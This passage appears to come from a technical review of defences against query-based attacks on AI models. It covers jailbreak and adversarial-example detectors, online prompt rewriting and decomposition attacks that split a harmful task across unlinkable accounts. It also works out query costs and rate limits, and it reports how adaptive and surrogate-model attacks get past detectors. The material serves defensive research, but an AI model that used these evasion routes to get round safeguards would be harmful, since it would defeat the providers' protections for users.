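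AdvGuard caught 91% to 100% of attack queries mixed with harmless traffic, with a false-alarm rate of at most 3.4%. At a 3.4% rate, a service with a million legitimate queries a day would wrongly block 34,000 of them, compared with 1,000 at the 0.1% rate used for images. AdvGuard took about 33 milliseconds per query. Nayan and colleagues do not consider attackers who cooperate across accounts.

*TwinGate* (2026) is designed for traffic that a provider can't link to particular users. According to *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026), it looks up similar earlier requests in an index shared by all users and reuses its decisions about them. It targets people who split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. These may share little wording, so they are harder to connect than probes around one input.

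A defence can also learn from an attack while it is under way. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (2025) proposes rewriting prompts before they reach the model and updating the rewriter whenever an attacker submits a new variant. Against five iterative attacks on three models, this defence outperformed five existing defences based on rewriting. It also improved the models' performance on harmless tasks.

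These systems compare text. A provider whose model also accepts images would need an image detector as well, because an attacker can keep the question the same and change only the pixels.

### Limits and prices

Prices are a weak barrier to repeated querying. OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.1 Sol, and $0.10 and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna. A query with 1,000 input tokens for a picture and a question, and 100 output tokens including any reasoning, would cost $0.003 on Sol and $0.00015 on Luna. The table applies these prices to query counts from attacks on other models, so it shows what that many queries would cost but not how well the attacks would work on Sol or Luna.

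| Attack that supplies the count | Queries | Cost on Sol | Cost on Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning attack by Zhao and colleagues (2023) | 808 | $2.42 | $0.12 |
| Classifier attack with all probabilities | 11,550 | $35 | $1.73 |
| Classifier attack with labels only | 2.7 million | $8,100 | $405 |

An extra 1,000 output tokens of reasoning per query would more than quadruple the cost on Sol. But prices also fall. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%.

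Detection makes attacks more expensive. Chen, Carlini and Wagner estimated that avoiding their detector entirely would raise the cost of one adversarial image from about $20 to about $1,500 at Google's 2019 prices. Storing each user's last 10,000 queries for the detector would have cost the provider less than a tenth of a cent per month.

For a free service such as OpenAI's moderation model, only the rate limit restricts the number of queries. OpenAI limits the free tier of *omni moderation latest* to 250 requests and 10,000 tokens a minute, and 5,000 requests a day. One step of the safety search by Saglam and Kalogerias scores nine replies of 128 tokens, so the token limit allows eight steps a minute and the daily limit allows 555 steps. This hardly affects a search that usually needs one or two steps per prompt. An attack with 11,550 queries would take three days, and a single coordinate-by-coordinate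 gradient for a 126-token prompt would take more than 100 days. Attackers can shorten these times proportionally by using several accounts.

### Combinations under adaptive testing

In tests by Qin and colleagues, where the attacks used their best probe sizes and numbers of repeats, adversarial training with added noise was the strongest combination. It stopped 86% of the attacks that estimate gradients with Gaussian probes. But Square Attack succeeded on 61% of images, and accuracy on unattacked images was almost 17 points lower than without a defence.

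Chen, Carlini and Wagner combined detection with adversarial training because a query detector can't catch an attacker who prepares the image on a surrogate model and sends only the finished result. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on adversarial examples made for several other models. Untargeted examples from a surrogate then caused errors on 14% to 16% of images, compared with 59% to 74% before the training. The classifier's error rate on unaltered images rose from 8% to 15%, so the surrogate attack added almost no errors beyond those the trained classifier already made.

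The combination did not stop query-based attacks. The most successful attack worked on 95% of images and triggered 391 detections per success, so the protection again depends on how much 391 accounts cost.

Rejecting individual queries has resisted attacks better. Lee and colleagues tested an adaptive attack that succeeded against Blacklight on 35% or 55% of ImageNet images, depending on which basic attack it modified. The attack never succeeded within 50,000 queries against their own similarity test, which rounds pixels more coarsely and keeps part of the rounding secret. Each figure comes from only 20 images, so having no successes is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 14%.
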